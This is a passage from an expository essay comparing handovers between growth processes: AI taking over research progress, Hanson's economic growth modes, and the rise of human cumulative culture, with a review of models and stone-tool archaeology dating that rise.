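$$1 - \frac{1}{m}.$$

A speed-up of 1.25 implies a share of 20%, and the crossover comes at a speed-up of $m = 2$. During the handover, the share rises from 10% at a speed-up of 1.11 to 90% at a speed-up of 10.

Putting Amdahl's law into this formula gives a share of $f(1-1/k)$, which is almost equal to $f$ when AI is very fast. The share therefore rises in step with automation, while most of the speed-up comes near the end, after AI already accounts for most progress. Suppose automation rises steadily from 0 to 100% over ten years, with AI working 100 times as fast as people. AI accounts for half of current progress after about five years and 90% after about nine. The speed-up then rises from 10 to 100 in the last eleven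 months.

Shares calculated this way stop making sense when progress needs both AI and human researchers. If AI makes research ten times as fast, its share of the credit is 90% by this formula. But if the human researchers left and nobody else could do their part, progress would stop, so by the same reasoning their share is 100%, and the two shares add up to 190%. Chan and colleagues similarly point out that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many human researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast.

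Another way to assign credit is to ask what a little more of each input would do. Take a made-up case in which human labour $H$ and AI labour $M$ produce research at a rate of

$$\frac{1}{1/H + 1/M}.$$

When $H = 1$ and $M = 99$, another 1% of human labour would raise output by about 0.99%, whereas another 1% of AI labour would raise it by only 0.01%. Yet removing all the AI would reduce output to zero, so the $1-1/m$ formula gives AI a share of 100%. The more plentiful AI labour becomes, the less another unit of it adds. The speed-up $m$ is still the best number to ask for when deciding whether AI has passed the crossover, as long as nobody reads $1-1/m$ as AI's share of a fixed total.

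The same difficulty affects genes and culture. Culture couldn't exist without genes for a brain that can learn, but that doesn't make genes responsible for improvements to the parka.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson used this kind of mathematics to describe all of human economic history. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, took 54 estimates of total world production, going back to two million BC, and fitted three exponential "modes" to them: hunting, farming and industry. A simple sum of three exponentials fitted badly, so Hanson combined each pair of modes, $x$ and $y$, with the formula

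$$(x^\rho + y^\rho)^{1/\rho}.$$

The power $\rho$ sets how sharp the transition is. At $\rho = 1$, the formula is an ordinary sum. When $\rho$ is above 1, the modes replace each other, and in the extreme case the economy switches instantly to the larger one. When $\rho$ is between 0 and 1, the modes complement each other and the transition is slower. These are the fitted values from the May 2000 revision.

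| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest mode | Power of the transition into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | not estimated |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 0.094 |

Hanson argues that the change to farming was sharp because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. Industry and agriculture helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and industrial technology improved farms.

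The formula for the length of a handover extends easily to this model. Total growth is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the faster mode's weight is $y^\rho/(x^\rho+y^\rho)$. Raising both modes to the power $\rho$ multiplies their growth rates by $\rho$, so the handover lasts

$$T = \frac{\ln 81}{\rho\,(b-a)}.$$

On Hanson's figures, this gives a handover of about 2,400 years for farming and 430 for industry. A simple sum would give about 5,800 and 40. Farming took over more slowly than industry in years, but far more abruptly relative to the doubling time of the economy it replaced. Its handover lasted about 1% of the time the hunting economy took to double, whereas industry's lasted almost half the farming economy's doubling time.

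Hanson's date of 2020 for industry looks very late because it marks the year when the industrial mode becomes larger than the farming mode. A fast-growing mode supplies most of the growth long before then. On the same figures, industry began to supply more than half of economic growth around 1540, and farming around 7900 BC. If crossover means supplying most of the current progress, it came about 480 years before Hanson's date for industry and 3,000 years before his date for farming.

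Hanson also looked for signs of the industrial mode from when it was still small. In 1750 the world economy took around a century to double, but the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since then. A fast process can be easy to find before it has much effect on the total, if people know where to look.

In Hanson's model, each new growth mode grew more than 100 times as fast as the one before it. He inferred that another mode might arrive within a century, with the economy doubling every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of his final version, he puts the doubling time in days and says the evidence only "weakly" suggests this.

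That caution is justified, because the series contains only two transitions between economic modes. Hanson adds the earlier growth of animal brains as a third case, but concedes that brain size is not obviously comparable with production. The two fitted powers differ by a factor of 25, so they are almost no help in predicting how sharp the next transition would be. The model has also forecast poorly. When fitted only to data up to 1900, it predicted that world production would grow 22-fold by 2000, but it grew 37-fold. The fitted values imply that production would double about every 13 years in the early twenty-first century. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports that the world economy doubled between 2000 and 2019.

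The data for early periods are even weaker than the number of transitions suggests. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced the standard population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel still found a one-off jump around the Industrial Revolution at least as plausible as continuous acceleration. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments. He argued that three exponentials should fit better than one accelerating curve because they have many more adjustable numbers, but that they fit the period since 1500, which has the best data, terribly.

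The main alternative is hyperbolic growth, which explains acceleration without separate growth modes by having the growth rate rise as the economy gets larger. Such a curve reaches infinity on a definite date. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to world population and calculated that date as Friday 13 November 2026, which has now passed without the population becoming infinite. Roodman's version, which allows for random shocks, gives a median date of 2047 for the world economy. It fits the Industrial Revolution poorly, giving only about a one in ten chance of growth as fast as the world had achieved by 1820.

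In the discussion of Garfinkel's post, Roodman criticised Hanson's approach for having no proper statistical test of fit and no simple theory of why growth should come in episodes. The lack of a theory matters because the formula, taken literally, implies that all three modes have existed from the beginning. If industry had doubled every 6.3 years until 2020, its income in 4856 BC would have been less than $10^{-300}$ of one person's subsistence income. Industry must have started at some point, but nothing in the formula determines when or why. Hanson suggests that a faster mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or level of technology.

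### What makes a handover gradual or abrupt

For independent processes, the length of the handover depends mostly on how much faster the new one grows. If its contribution grows twice as fast as the old one's, the handover lasts 6.3 doublings of the old contribution. If it grows 100 times as fast, the handover lasts about 6% of one doubling. Anyone used to the old pace would find that abrupt, even though both processes grow steadily.

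Christiano has proposed that an AI takeoff counts as gradual if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year doubling starts. According to Astral Codex Ten, he expects this to happen. Suppose the existing economy keeps doubling every 25 years, and an independent automated sector doubles every nine months. World output completes its first four-year doubling when the new sector is 83% as large as the old economy. The first one-year doubling starts later, when the new sector is 187% as large, so this takeoff is gradual. Shortening the automated sector's doubling time to six months is enough to make the takeoff fail the test, because the one-year doubling then starts when the new sector is 49% as large as the old economy, before the four-year doubling finishes at 80%.

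Christiano worked through a slower example in the discussion of Garfinkel's post, in which an automated sector doubles every one or two years. When the sector makes up 10% of the economy, it adds about 5 percentage points to annual growth, and one or two years later it adds 10. Christiano thought bottlenecks in the real economy would make the change even more gradual.

Bottlenecks slow the early stages but can make the end more abrupt. If AI takes over research tasks at a steady pace, its share of progress rises gradually, but research speeds up sharply only near the end. This late speed-up is smaller if the last tasks are especially hard to automate or if computers to run the AI are scarce. It is larger if many of the remaining tasks require the same missing ability, because one advance would remove several bottlenecks at once. A similar threshold may have held back cumulative culture, which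 cannot build up until people copy one another well enough.

The growth rates may also change during the handover. Suppose the ratio of AI's contribution to humans' takes six months to double the first time, and AI then speeds up its own improvement so that each doubling takes 20% less time than the last. The handover then takes 1.9 years rather than 3.2. If research gets harder instead and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, the handover takes about five and a half years.

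## Why cumulative culture started rarely and could be lost

Cumulative culture is nearly unique to humans, although it improves abilities so much faster than genes do that one might expect natural selection to have produced it many times. Boyd and Richerson (1996), in *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, cite a review with 97 examples of socially learned feeding habits, in animals as different as baboons, sparrows, lizards and fish. But an animal could have learned nearly all of these habits alone. The only cases of cumulative culture that Boyd and Richerson knew of were human traditions, birdsong dialects and perhaps some chimpanzee behaviour.

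Whether culture accumulates depends on what learners get from one another. A young monkey that follows its mother ends up where certain foods grow, and learns by itself to eat them. Researchers call this local enhancement. It can keep a habit going for generations, but it can't improve one. Suppose an early human discovers how to knock sharp flakes off a stone, and companions who spend time near the same stones make the same discovery. If one of them finds a way to make better flakes, the improvement is lost when that person dies, because everyone else works out flaking for themselves. In observational learning, a learner watches how someone does a thing and copies it, so the next person can start with the better method.

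Intelligence and group living are apparently not enough to produce observational learning. Cebus monkeys use tools, live in groups and can master very demanding tasks in captivity, yet laboratory studies found no evidence that they learn by observation. Boyd and Richerson therefore treated observational learning as a special capacity that has some drawback for the animal, and asked when natural selection would favour it.

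### A capacity with nothing to learn

In the simpler of their two models, an animal either has a useful skill or lacks it. Having the skill adds $D$ to the animal's fitness, which is roughly its expected number of surviving offspring. In each generation, the environment changes with probability $\gamma$, making the old skill useless. Individual learners find the right skill with probability $\delta$, and trying lowers their fitness by $C_I$. Social learners first watch $n$ members of the previous generation. If one of these has a skill that still works, they acquire it, which lowers their fitness by $C_S$; otherwise they try on their own, as individual learners do. The capacity for social learning lowers their fitness by $K$ whether or not they learn anything from others.

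Social learners can spread when they are rare if

$$\left[1-(1-\delta)^n\right](1-\gamma)\left[D(1-\delta)+C_I-C_S\right] > K.$$

The first bracket is the chance that at least one of the $n$ animals has the old skill, $1-\gamma$ is the chance that the skill still works, and the last bracket is the gain from learning socially instead of alone. When social learners are rare, they watch individual learners, so the first bracket depends on how easily an animal can find the skill by itself.

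Once social learning is common, the skill spreads further in every generation in which the environment stays the same. For learners who watch one other animal, the condition for social learning to persist is

$$\frac{\delta(1-\gamma)\left[D(1-\delta)+C_I-C_S\right]}{\gamma+(1-\gamma)\delta} > K.$$

The numerator is the benefit that a rare social learner would get. The denominator is small if the skill is hard to find and the environment rarely changes, which makes the fraction much larger than that benefit.

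Suppose that 2% of animals can find the skill alone, the environment changes once in 100 generations, and both kinds of learning reduce fitness equally. The capacity for social learning can then spread from rarity only if it reduces fitness by less than 1.9% of the skill's benefit. Once it is common, it can persist with a loss of up to 65% of that benefit. The skill is equally useful in both cases, but a rare social learner has a 2% chance of watching a skilled animal, compared with 67% in a population of social learners. If half of all animals can find the skill alone, the two limits are 25% and 49%, so the barrier is much smaller. Watching more animals also helps. In the 2% case, if a rare social learner watches ten others, the limit for spreading rises from 1.9% to 18%.

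Nobody in this model can improve the skill. Boyd and Richerson's other model allows gradual improvement in a trait such as the shape of a tool. Each learner starts from a mixture of an inborn default and what somebody in the previous generation did, then closes a small fraction $a$ of the remaining distance to the best shape. If nobody else imitates, everyone else has started from the default, so an imitator gains only what others worked out in one lifetime. Imitation can spread from rarity only if

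$$(1-\gamma)\,aH > C,$$

where $C$ is the cost of imitating and $H$ measures how badly the default suits the environment on average.

If $a$ is 5%, the first imitators gain less than 5% of $H$. In a population of imitators, each generation starts where the last one finished, so the population closes half the distance to the best shape in about 14 generations and 90% in 45. As long as people learn faster than the environment changes, imitation persists unless its disadvantages amount to a substantial fraction of this accumulated gain.

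Boyd and Richerson call the barrier an "adaptive valley". The benefits of cumulative culture would far outweigh the disadvantages of having the capacity for it, but only after the capacity has become common, and natural selection cannot favour a trait for benefits that do not exist yet. Boyd and Richerson suggest that the capacity began as a side effect of some other adaptation. One candidate is theory of mind, the understanding that others have their own beliefs and goals. It may have evolved because it helped individuals predict what their companions would do, and may later have helped them imitate. The models explain why the capacity might have needed an indirect origin like this, but they don't show that it evolved this way in our ancestors.

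The valley may be shallower if accurate copying saves a lot of work. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (Montrey and Shultz, 2020) compares two kinds of learner facing a problem with several parts, such as the best length, thickness and balance of a spear. Rough copiers look at a few spears and fill the gaps with their own guesses. Accurate copiers copy someone else's whole design. Accurate copying can spread when it is rare, even before any culture has accumulated, because it gives the learner a finished design without the trials that went into it. But it needs a population that already does plenty of individual learning, and it does best with complex designs and hard problems. Copying a complicated spear requires no more extra brain tissue than copying a simple one, and it brings a larger benefit. Rough copying does well under nearly opposite conditions, when individual learning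 takes a lot of effort and problems are easy. That could explain why so many animals learn socially but so few build on what they learn.

### Why copying can leave a population no better off

Copying can spread without benefiting the population. Rogers (1988) showed this in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* with an imaginary species, the "snerdwump". Its environment has two possible states, each with its own right behaviour. The right behaviour adds $b$ to a snerdwump's basic fitness $w$, and the wrong one subtracts $b$. Individual learners always find the right behaviour but lose a fraction $c$ of the benefit in doing so, so their fitness is $w+b(1-c)$. Social learners copy a random member of the previous generation. Each generation, the environment's state is redrawn at random with probability $u$.

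If copying is free and a share $p$ of the population copies, the average fitness of a copier is

$$w + b\,\frac{(1-p)(1-u)}{1-p(1-u)}.$$

Take $w = 1$, $b = 1$, $c = 0.5$ and $u = 0.1$. Individual learners have a fitness of 1.5. The first copier has a fitness of 1.9, because it copies someone who examined the environment only a generation ago and loses no fitness by examining it itself. Copying therefore spreads. As it does, more copiers copy other copiers, and their information gets older. When 89% of the population copies, a copier's fitness has dropped to 1.5 and copying stops spreading. The average fitness of snerdwumps is then the same as if copying had never evolved.

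This result is known as Rogers' paradox. *Model 18*, an online tutorial by Alex Mesoudi, reproduces it in a simulation of 10,000 individuals. Copiers grow to about 80% of the population, but average fitness keeps fluctuating around the level that individual learners reach without copiers.

Human culture plainly helps people survive, so it must have something that snerdwump culture lacks. Rogers named four possible differences. Snerdwumps are no more likely to copy successful individuals than unsuccessful ones, they don't prefer better behaviours, they never improve what they have copied, and they don't consider the quality of their information when deciding how to learn. Mesoudi's tutorial covers "critical" social learners, who copy first and work things out for themselves if the copied behaviour fails. With the numbers above, a population of critical learners would have an average fitness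 of 1.975, because the environment changes in only one generation in 20 and individual learning lowers their fitness only then.

That figure assumes that learners notice failure immediately and without effort. A hunter soon finds out that a new spear flies badly, but it is much harder to tell whether a herbal remedy works if most patients would recover without it. Useless remedies can therefore stay in use for a long time, even among critical learners.

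### Brains, knowledge and the fidelity threshold

Boyd and Richerson treated the burden of learning as fixed, but as knowledge accumulates, animals also need brains that can hold it. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) simulates brains, learning and knowledge evolving together. It proposes that brains evolved to store and manage useful knowledge, whether animals acquire it alone or from others.

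Each simulated individual inherits four traits from a single parent, with occasional mutations: its brain size, its tendency to learn from others, its tendency to learn from adults other than its parent, and its ability to pick out the most knowledgeable of those adults. It first learns from its parent or by itself. It may then learn again, alone or from other adults, and it keeps the new knowledge only if it is more than it had before. One individual in ten moves to another group. Individuals that survive can reproduce, and those that know more tend to have more offspring. Groups that know more can also support more members.

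How much an individual learns alone depends on its brain size. An individual that learns from others gets, on average, its teacher's knowledge multiplied by the transmission fidelity $\tau$, the share that survives being passed on. Both kinds of learning involve some luck, so a pupil occasionally surpasses its teacher, but no individual can know more than its brain can hold.

Brains are expensive. An individual with brain size $b$ and knowledge $a$ dies before reproducing with probability

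$$\frac{b^2}{10{,}000}\,e^{-\lambda a/b},$$

where $\lambda$ represents how much knowledge helps with survival in that environment. An empty brain of size 50 means a 25% chance of dying young. If the same brain is full and $\lambda = 1$, the chance falls to 9%. An empty brain of size 100 is always fatal. A large brain is therefore worth having only if there is enough knowledge around to fill it.

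Muthukrishna and colleagues simulated 50 groups of ten individuals. At the start, everyone had a tiny brain and no knowledge, and learned only by themselves. Each run lasted 200,000 generations, equivalent to five or six million years of human evolution, and they did five runs for each combination of settings. They also ran versions in which everyone began as a social learner. They counted a group's culture as cumulative if an individual with an average brain had less than a 0.1% chance of acquiring the group's average knowledge alone.

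Cumulative culture appeared under a wide range of conditions once fidelity exceeded about 85%, provided everyone began as a social learner. It required nearly 100% fidelity when everyone began by learning alone, which is closer to the truth for our distant ancestors. Even in populations that began with social learners, individuals who learned alone quickly took over because there was nothing yet to copy. Social learning recovered only after the lone learners had produced enough knowledge to be worth copying.

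A simple calculation shows why fidelity matters so much. Suppose each generation retains a share $\tau$ of what the previous one knew and adds one unit of its own. Knowledge grows until the losses equal the additions, at

$$\frac{1}{1-\tau}$$

units. That is 4 units at a fidelity of 0.75, 6.7 at 0.85, 20 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. This ceiling rises smoothly, without a threshold. The threshold in the simulation probably comes from feedback, since more knowledge supports larger brains and larger groups, which in turn can hold and produce more knowledge.

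Cumulative culture required more than high-fidelity copying. The ancestors had to be fairly good at learning alone, or there would have been little to copy, but not so good that social learning had no advantage. Knowledge had to improve survival enough to offset the disadvantages of a large brain. Reproduction also could not be too unequal. When the most knowledgeable individuals had most of the offspring, populations quickly evolved larger brains for learning alone, lost the variation from which social learning could have evolved, and often died out. Cumulative culture was most likely when knowledge very slightly increased the number of offspring a parent had, and less likely when it had no effect on that number.

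The figure of 0.85 applies only to this simulation and is not an estimate for real humans. Muthukrishna and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.1% cut-off and the size at which an empty brain becomes fatal were arbitrary. They also deliberately put social learners at a disadvantage by letting them miss the second round of learning altogether, which may exaggerate how much fidelity is needed. Fidelity stayed fixed during each run, but real teaching and imitation could improve. The gap between the two starting points is more trustworthy than either number, because Boyd and Richerson found the same gap with much simpler models.

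A species that crosses the threshold also becomes dependent on what it has learned. Its large brains are an advantage only while they are full of learned knowledge, so a lasting drop in how accurately people learn from each other, or in their access to knowledgeable people, would favor smaller brains again. People would start to lose skills long before genes could respond.

### How a population can lose a skill

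Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the Australian mainland between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including fishing spears with several prongs, nets, boomerangs and sewn bark canoes. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago and one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago, and bone tools disappear from the record soon afterwards. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argued that the Tasmanians had lost skills because too few people were left to learn from.

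In Henrich's model, each of $N$ learners tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Learners typically fall short of that person's skill by an amount $\alpha$, but their results vary, with a spread of $\beta$, and a few of them do better than the person they copied. A larger population has more of these lucky learners, so its best member is likely to be better. The average skill $\bar z$ changes in each generation by

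$$\Delta \bar z = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N).$$

The constant 0.577 comes from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that Henrich used for the learners' results. Setting the change to zero gives the smallest population that can maintain the skill:

$$N^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}.$$

The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ measures how hard the skill is to copy. The table shows what happens to three skills when the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000.

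| Difficulty ($\alpha/\beta$) | Learners needed ($N^*$) | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 227 | +2.87β | +1.48β |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.87β | −0.52β |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.13β | −1.52β |

The easiest skill keeps improving in the smaller population, though more slowly, while the middle one goes from improvement to decline. Henrich saw this pattern in Tasmania, where stone tools became somewhat finer while bone tools disappeared. He estimated that the island had 800 to 1,000 potential learners of any one skill when Europeans arrived, based on a population of 4,000 and a division of labour between men and women. But nobody had measured $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a real tool, so the model could show that such losses were possible but could not predict which tools would be lost.

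One alternative explanation is that the Tasmanians gave up tools they didn't need in their climate. Henrich replied by pointing to Tierra del Fuego, which is colder and has similar animals. People there made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps, using seven tools, and hunted with nets, snares and barbed spears.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, criticised both the model and the example. They argued that bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians kept making baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make. If a shrinking population loses its most difficult skills first, the Tasmanians should have stopped making canoes before they stopped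 making bone points.

Their main theoretical objection was that people in small societies don't simply copy the most skilled person. Many children learn mostly from their parents. In simulations where everyone learned only from a parent, or everyone copied the majority, population size had no effect on skill.

The reply, by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, was that Henrich had already allowed for parents in 2004. If people copy the best with probability $p$ and a parent the rest of the time, the change in skill becomes

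$$\Delta \bar z = p\left[-\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)\right].$$

Skills now change more slowly, but the minimum population is the same unless $p$ is exactly zero. This version assumes that children match their parents' skill on average. If they lost as much skill as other learners do, the minimum would rise, but with $p = 0.5$ it would at most double, because half the learners would still be copying the best. Field studies also suggest that people often learn from their parents first and then from anyone who is noticeably better. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters. The model's defenders have the better argument on this point.

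Henrich and colleagues responded less well on Tasmania. They left the archaeological dispute for a separate paper and said that the theory depended little on this one case. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the objection about bone points.

Comparisons between societies have given mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other explanation for how complex a society's tools were. Two found an effect of population size, one among ten fishing and farming groups in Oceania and the other among 45 small food-producing societies. The other six found none, and four of those found that only environmental risk mattered. Henrich and colleagues objected that several of the negative studies had used census figures, whereas the theory concerns the number of people who share information. A band of 50 that regularly visits its neighbours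 may be learning from thousands of people. This is a fair objection, but unless researchers measure those contacts independently, they could use it to dismiss almost any negative result.

Laboratory experiments can control who learns from whom. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had people in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets, which were harder to make, after watching a demonstration of both. The larger groups lost less of what they had been shown, improved on it more often, and were more likely to keep both skills. The experiment supports the mechanism Henrich proposed, but it can't show that this mechanism shrank the Tasmanian toolkit, because groups of 16 playing a computer game differ from a population of thousands in too many ways.

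### Slow progress beyond the threshold

Passing a threshold of this kind need not make progress fast. Henrich's equation can be rewritten as

$$\Delta \bar z = \beta \ln\!\left(\frac{N}{N^*}\right).$$

Average skill declines in a population below the minimum and stays constant in one exactly at it. With ten times the minimum number of learners, average skill rises by $2.3\beta$ per generation, but with only 10% more than the minimum, it rises by about $0.1\beta$, so the improvement is imperceptible at first.

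Better copying also takes a long time to have its full effect. In the simple calculation above, raising fidelity from 0.95 to 0.99 lifts the ceiling on knowledge from 20 units to 100. But each generation still adds only one unit, so the population needs about 230 generations to get 90% of the way to the new ceiling. At 25 years per generation, that is nearly 6,000 years.

The capacity for accurate copying would also have had to spread through the population. A gene variant that gives its carriers 1% more surviving offspring takes about 1,400 generations, or 35,000 years, to spread from one person in 10,000 to 99% of the population. During most of that time, few people would carry the variant.

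Feedback can make the later stages much faster than the early ones. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (Markov and Markov, 2020) describes a model by Sergey Gavrilets and Aaron Vose in which males compete for mates using tricks that they occasionally invent and can learn from one another. Memory and learning ability also have disadvantages, and both stay close to zero for a long "dormant phase" because there are few tricks to learn. Once there are enough tricks that the benefits of a better memory outweigh its disadvantages, memory, learning ability and the number of tricks all rise together in what Gavrilets and Vose call a "cognitive explosion". Markov and Markov found similar runaway growth in their own simulation of competing groups, and it was faster when culture also made people live longer or allowed the population to grow.

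In *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009) argue that technology supports more people, who invent more technology, but that this feedback leads to a stable path of growth rather than ever-faster progress. The models therefore allow either a long, steady climb or a sudden acceleration after a long delay, and we can tell which happened only from dated remains.

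## What the archaeological record shows about the pace of the change

Hominins (humans and all their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) have made sharp-edged stones for at least 3.3 million years. Stone tools are the only things they made that survive from that whole period. To find out whether culture took the lead slowly or quickly, researchers therefore look for when making a stone tool began to require more knowledge than one person could have worked out alone.

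### Counting the steps in a stone tool

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, scored toolmaking methods from this whole period on a single scale. According to ScienceAlert, they covered 62 methods from 57 sites, from Africa to Greenland and the Pacific.

Paige and Perreault measured complexity in "procedural units", distinct techniques that a toolmaker can combine. *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years* (2023) lists 33 of them. Some are ways of removing flakes from the core, the block of stone that the toolmaker works on. The toolmaker can strike it with a stone hammer or a softer one, strike it through a punch, or press flakes off. Other units prepare the core for an important blow, for instance by trimming the place where the blow will land. Another is heating the stone so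 that it flakes better. Paige and Perreault read published descriptions of each site and marked each unit as present or absent, using a codebook of definitions and examples. The score is the number of units present. Repetition doesn't count, so a tool that took 200 blows with one hammer can score lower than one that took 30 blows with three kinds of hammer.

They also needed to know how high a toolmaker could score without cumulative culture, and estimated this from the tools of other primates and from experiments with people, including inexperienced knappers (people who shape stone by striking it). These baselines range from 1 to 6. Paige (2022) explains several of them in *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, a doctoral thesis based on an earlier version of the data. Chimpanzees that crack nuts with a hammer stone and an anvil score 2. Chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle, in the Republic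 of Congo, score 6 for a termite-fishing probe. They strip the leaves off a stick, trim it, split it, fray the end, separate the fibres into a brush, and straighten the brush when it gets bent. In an experiment by Moore and Perston, the knapper chose each striking point at random from the suitable ones, with no finished tool in mind. Some of the results still looked like handaxes or carefully prepared cores, and the most complex method scored 5.

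Before 1.8 million years ago, hominins' own methods scored between 2 and 4. Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* gives the example of a 2.6-million-year-old sharp flake from Ethiopia, which took three steps to make. Scores ranged from 4 to 7, barely above the baselines, between 1.8 million and 600,000 years ago, and from 5 to 18 after that. The most complex methods are less than 12,000 years old. One, from Finland, probably combined stone hammers, soft hammers, punches and pressure to make a single kind of blade.

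Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins relied on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago, early in the Middle Pleistocene (about 770,000 to 130,000 years ago). That is when stone tools first became significantly more complex than the baselines and when their complexity first rose quickly, as one would expect if toolmakers were building on what they had learned. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) adds other evidence from the Middle Pleistocene: hearths, regular control of fire, structures made of worked logs, and stone blades fixed to handles.

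In Paige's thesis, Neanderthal methods take 9 to 13 units, similar to the 7 to 15 for *Homo sapiens* methods from before 12,000 years ago. The simplest explanation is that both species inherited the capacity for cumulative culture from a common ancestor, although Paige compared only six Neanderthal methods with eleven of ours.

### How firm is the date of 600,000 years?

Paige's thesis dated hominins' reliance on culture to about 1.8 million years ago, when toolmakers at Nyabusosi in Uganda used a method that scores 7 for complexity, one more than the termite probe. In their 2024 paper, Paige and Perreault instead used the time when tools became significantly more complex than the baselines, about 600,000 years ago. The choice of criterion therefore moves the origin of cumulative culture by 1.2 million years.

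Richerson told Walker that a cut-off of six steps seemed arbitrary, and asked why it shouldn't be two. Six was chosen because it is the score of the termite probe, but that makes the cut-off depend on one community of chimpanzees. Young chimpanzees there take years to learn termite fishing, and few master all of it. If they build even slightly on one another's methods, the probe is a poor guide to what animals can do without cumulative culture. The right cut-off would then be lower and the date earlier.

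The acceleration is even harder to date. In the thesis, Paige used the methods that had set new records for complexity to estimate when those records began to rise faster, and found a 90% probability that it was between 740,000 and 40,000 years ago. But old sites are scarce, partly because erosion has had longer to destroy them. The thesis has 12 methods from before 770,000 years ago and 44 from after, and archaeologists are more likely to find a period's most complex tools if they have more sites from it. Paige therefore removed recent methods until they were as sparse as the ancient ones, and also allowed for errors in dating and counting. The 90% range then widened to the whole archaeological record, from 3.39 million years ago to the present, though the most probable dates were still in the last million years.

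That severe test leaves about three methods for the last 770,000 years, which could hardly reveal even a large change of pace. The result is not evidence against an acceleration, but it means we can't date one with any confidence. Recent change also tends to look faster because archaeologists measure it over shorter intervals, as they do with arrowheads and pottery.

Paige's other measure, the number of kinds of tool and core in each of 1,195 collections of stone tools, gives less sign of acceleration. The typical number rose from three before about 800,000 years ago to five afterwards, and to eight in the last 12,000 years, but a constant pace would also fit these data. The most varied collection in the sample, with 17 kinds, comes from Twin Rivers in Zambia and is about 200,000 years old. Toolmakers apparently kept adding steps to their methods long after their range of stone tools had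 stopped growing.

The sample has other weaknesses. It contains nothing from South America, West Africa or most of Asia. Archaeologists tend to describe the most advanced tools at a site in detail and pass over the simple ones. A single layer of soil may hold the work of many generations, making several short methods look like one long one.

Stone is also a small part of what hominins made. Richerson compared studying early culture through stone tools to looking through a keyhole, and Paige and Perreault accept that early hominins may have had complex techniques that are "archaeologically invisible". Mesoudi mentioned ropes, nets and wooden structures to Scientific American. At Gesher Benot Ya'aqov in Israel, where waterlogged ground preserved plants and bones from about 780,000 years ago, people ate fish, turtles and acorns. Some acorns are too bitter to eat until they are leached, which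 is not obvious, though Boyd pointed out that these may have been a sweet kind. Lost techniques like these could only move the start of cumulative culture earlier, so 600,000 years ago is best treated as the latest likely date for it.

### Did the first toolmakers copy one another?

Archaeologists disagree about whether the people who made stone tools during the first two million years or so learned the technique from one another at all. In *Early Stone Tools and Cultural Transmission*, Tennie, Premo and colleagues (2017) proposed that early tools were "latent solutions", which an individual could come up with alone in the right circumstances. They wanted archaeologists to assume this by default and to argue for accurate copying only where the tools can't be explained without it.

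Their proposal leaves room for local enhancement and other simple kinds of social learning. Tennie, Snyder and Planer (2025), in *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying*, point out that apes readily learn from one another where to go and what to handle, but rarely, if ever, copy a technique they could not have invented on their own. Early toolmakers may have learned the same way.

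Experimental evidence supports the claim that people can invent early knapping techniques without being taught. Snyder, Reeves and Tennie (2022), in *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission*, gave people stones and a puzzle that required a cutting edge, but no instruction or example. Participants who did not know how to knap reinvented the early techniques, usually within tens of minutes. The first flakes may even have been accidental. Proffitt, de Sousa Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *Flake production*, found that wild capuchin monkeys in Brazil unintentionally make sharp flakes while cracking nuts.

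Walker objected that the participants in such experiments had modern brains, about three times the size of an australopithecine's, and that what a modern adult works out in half an hour may have been beyond an early hominin. Richerson thought this quite possible, and suggested that one australopithecine in a hundred might have invented a tool and the other ninety-nine learned it from somebody else. Tennie and colleagues accept that latent solutions differ between species. An early handaxe might have been out of reach for the first hominins but within reach of *Homo erectus*, a larger-brained species that lived from about two million years ago. The experiment therefore shows that modern people can easily find the techniques alone, but it doesn't show whether earlier hominins could have done so.

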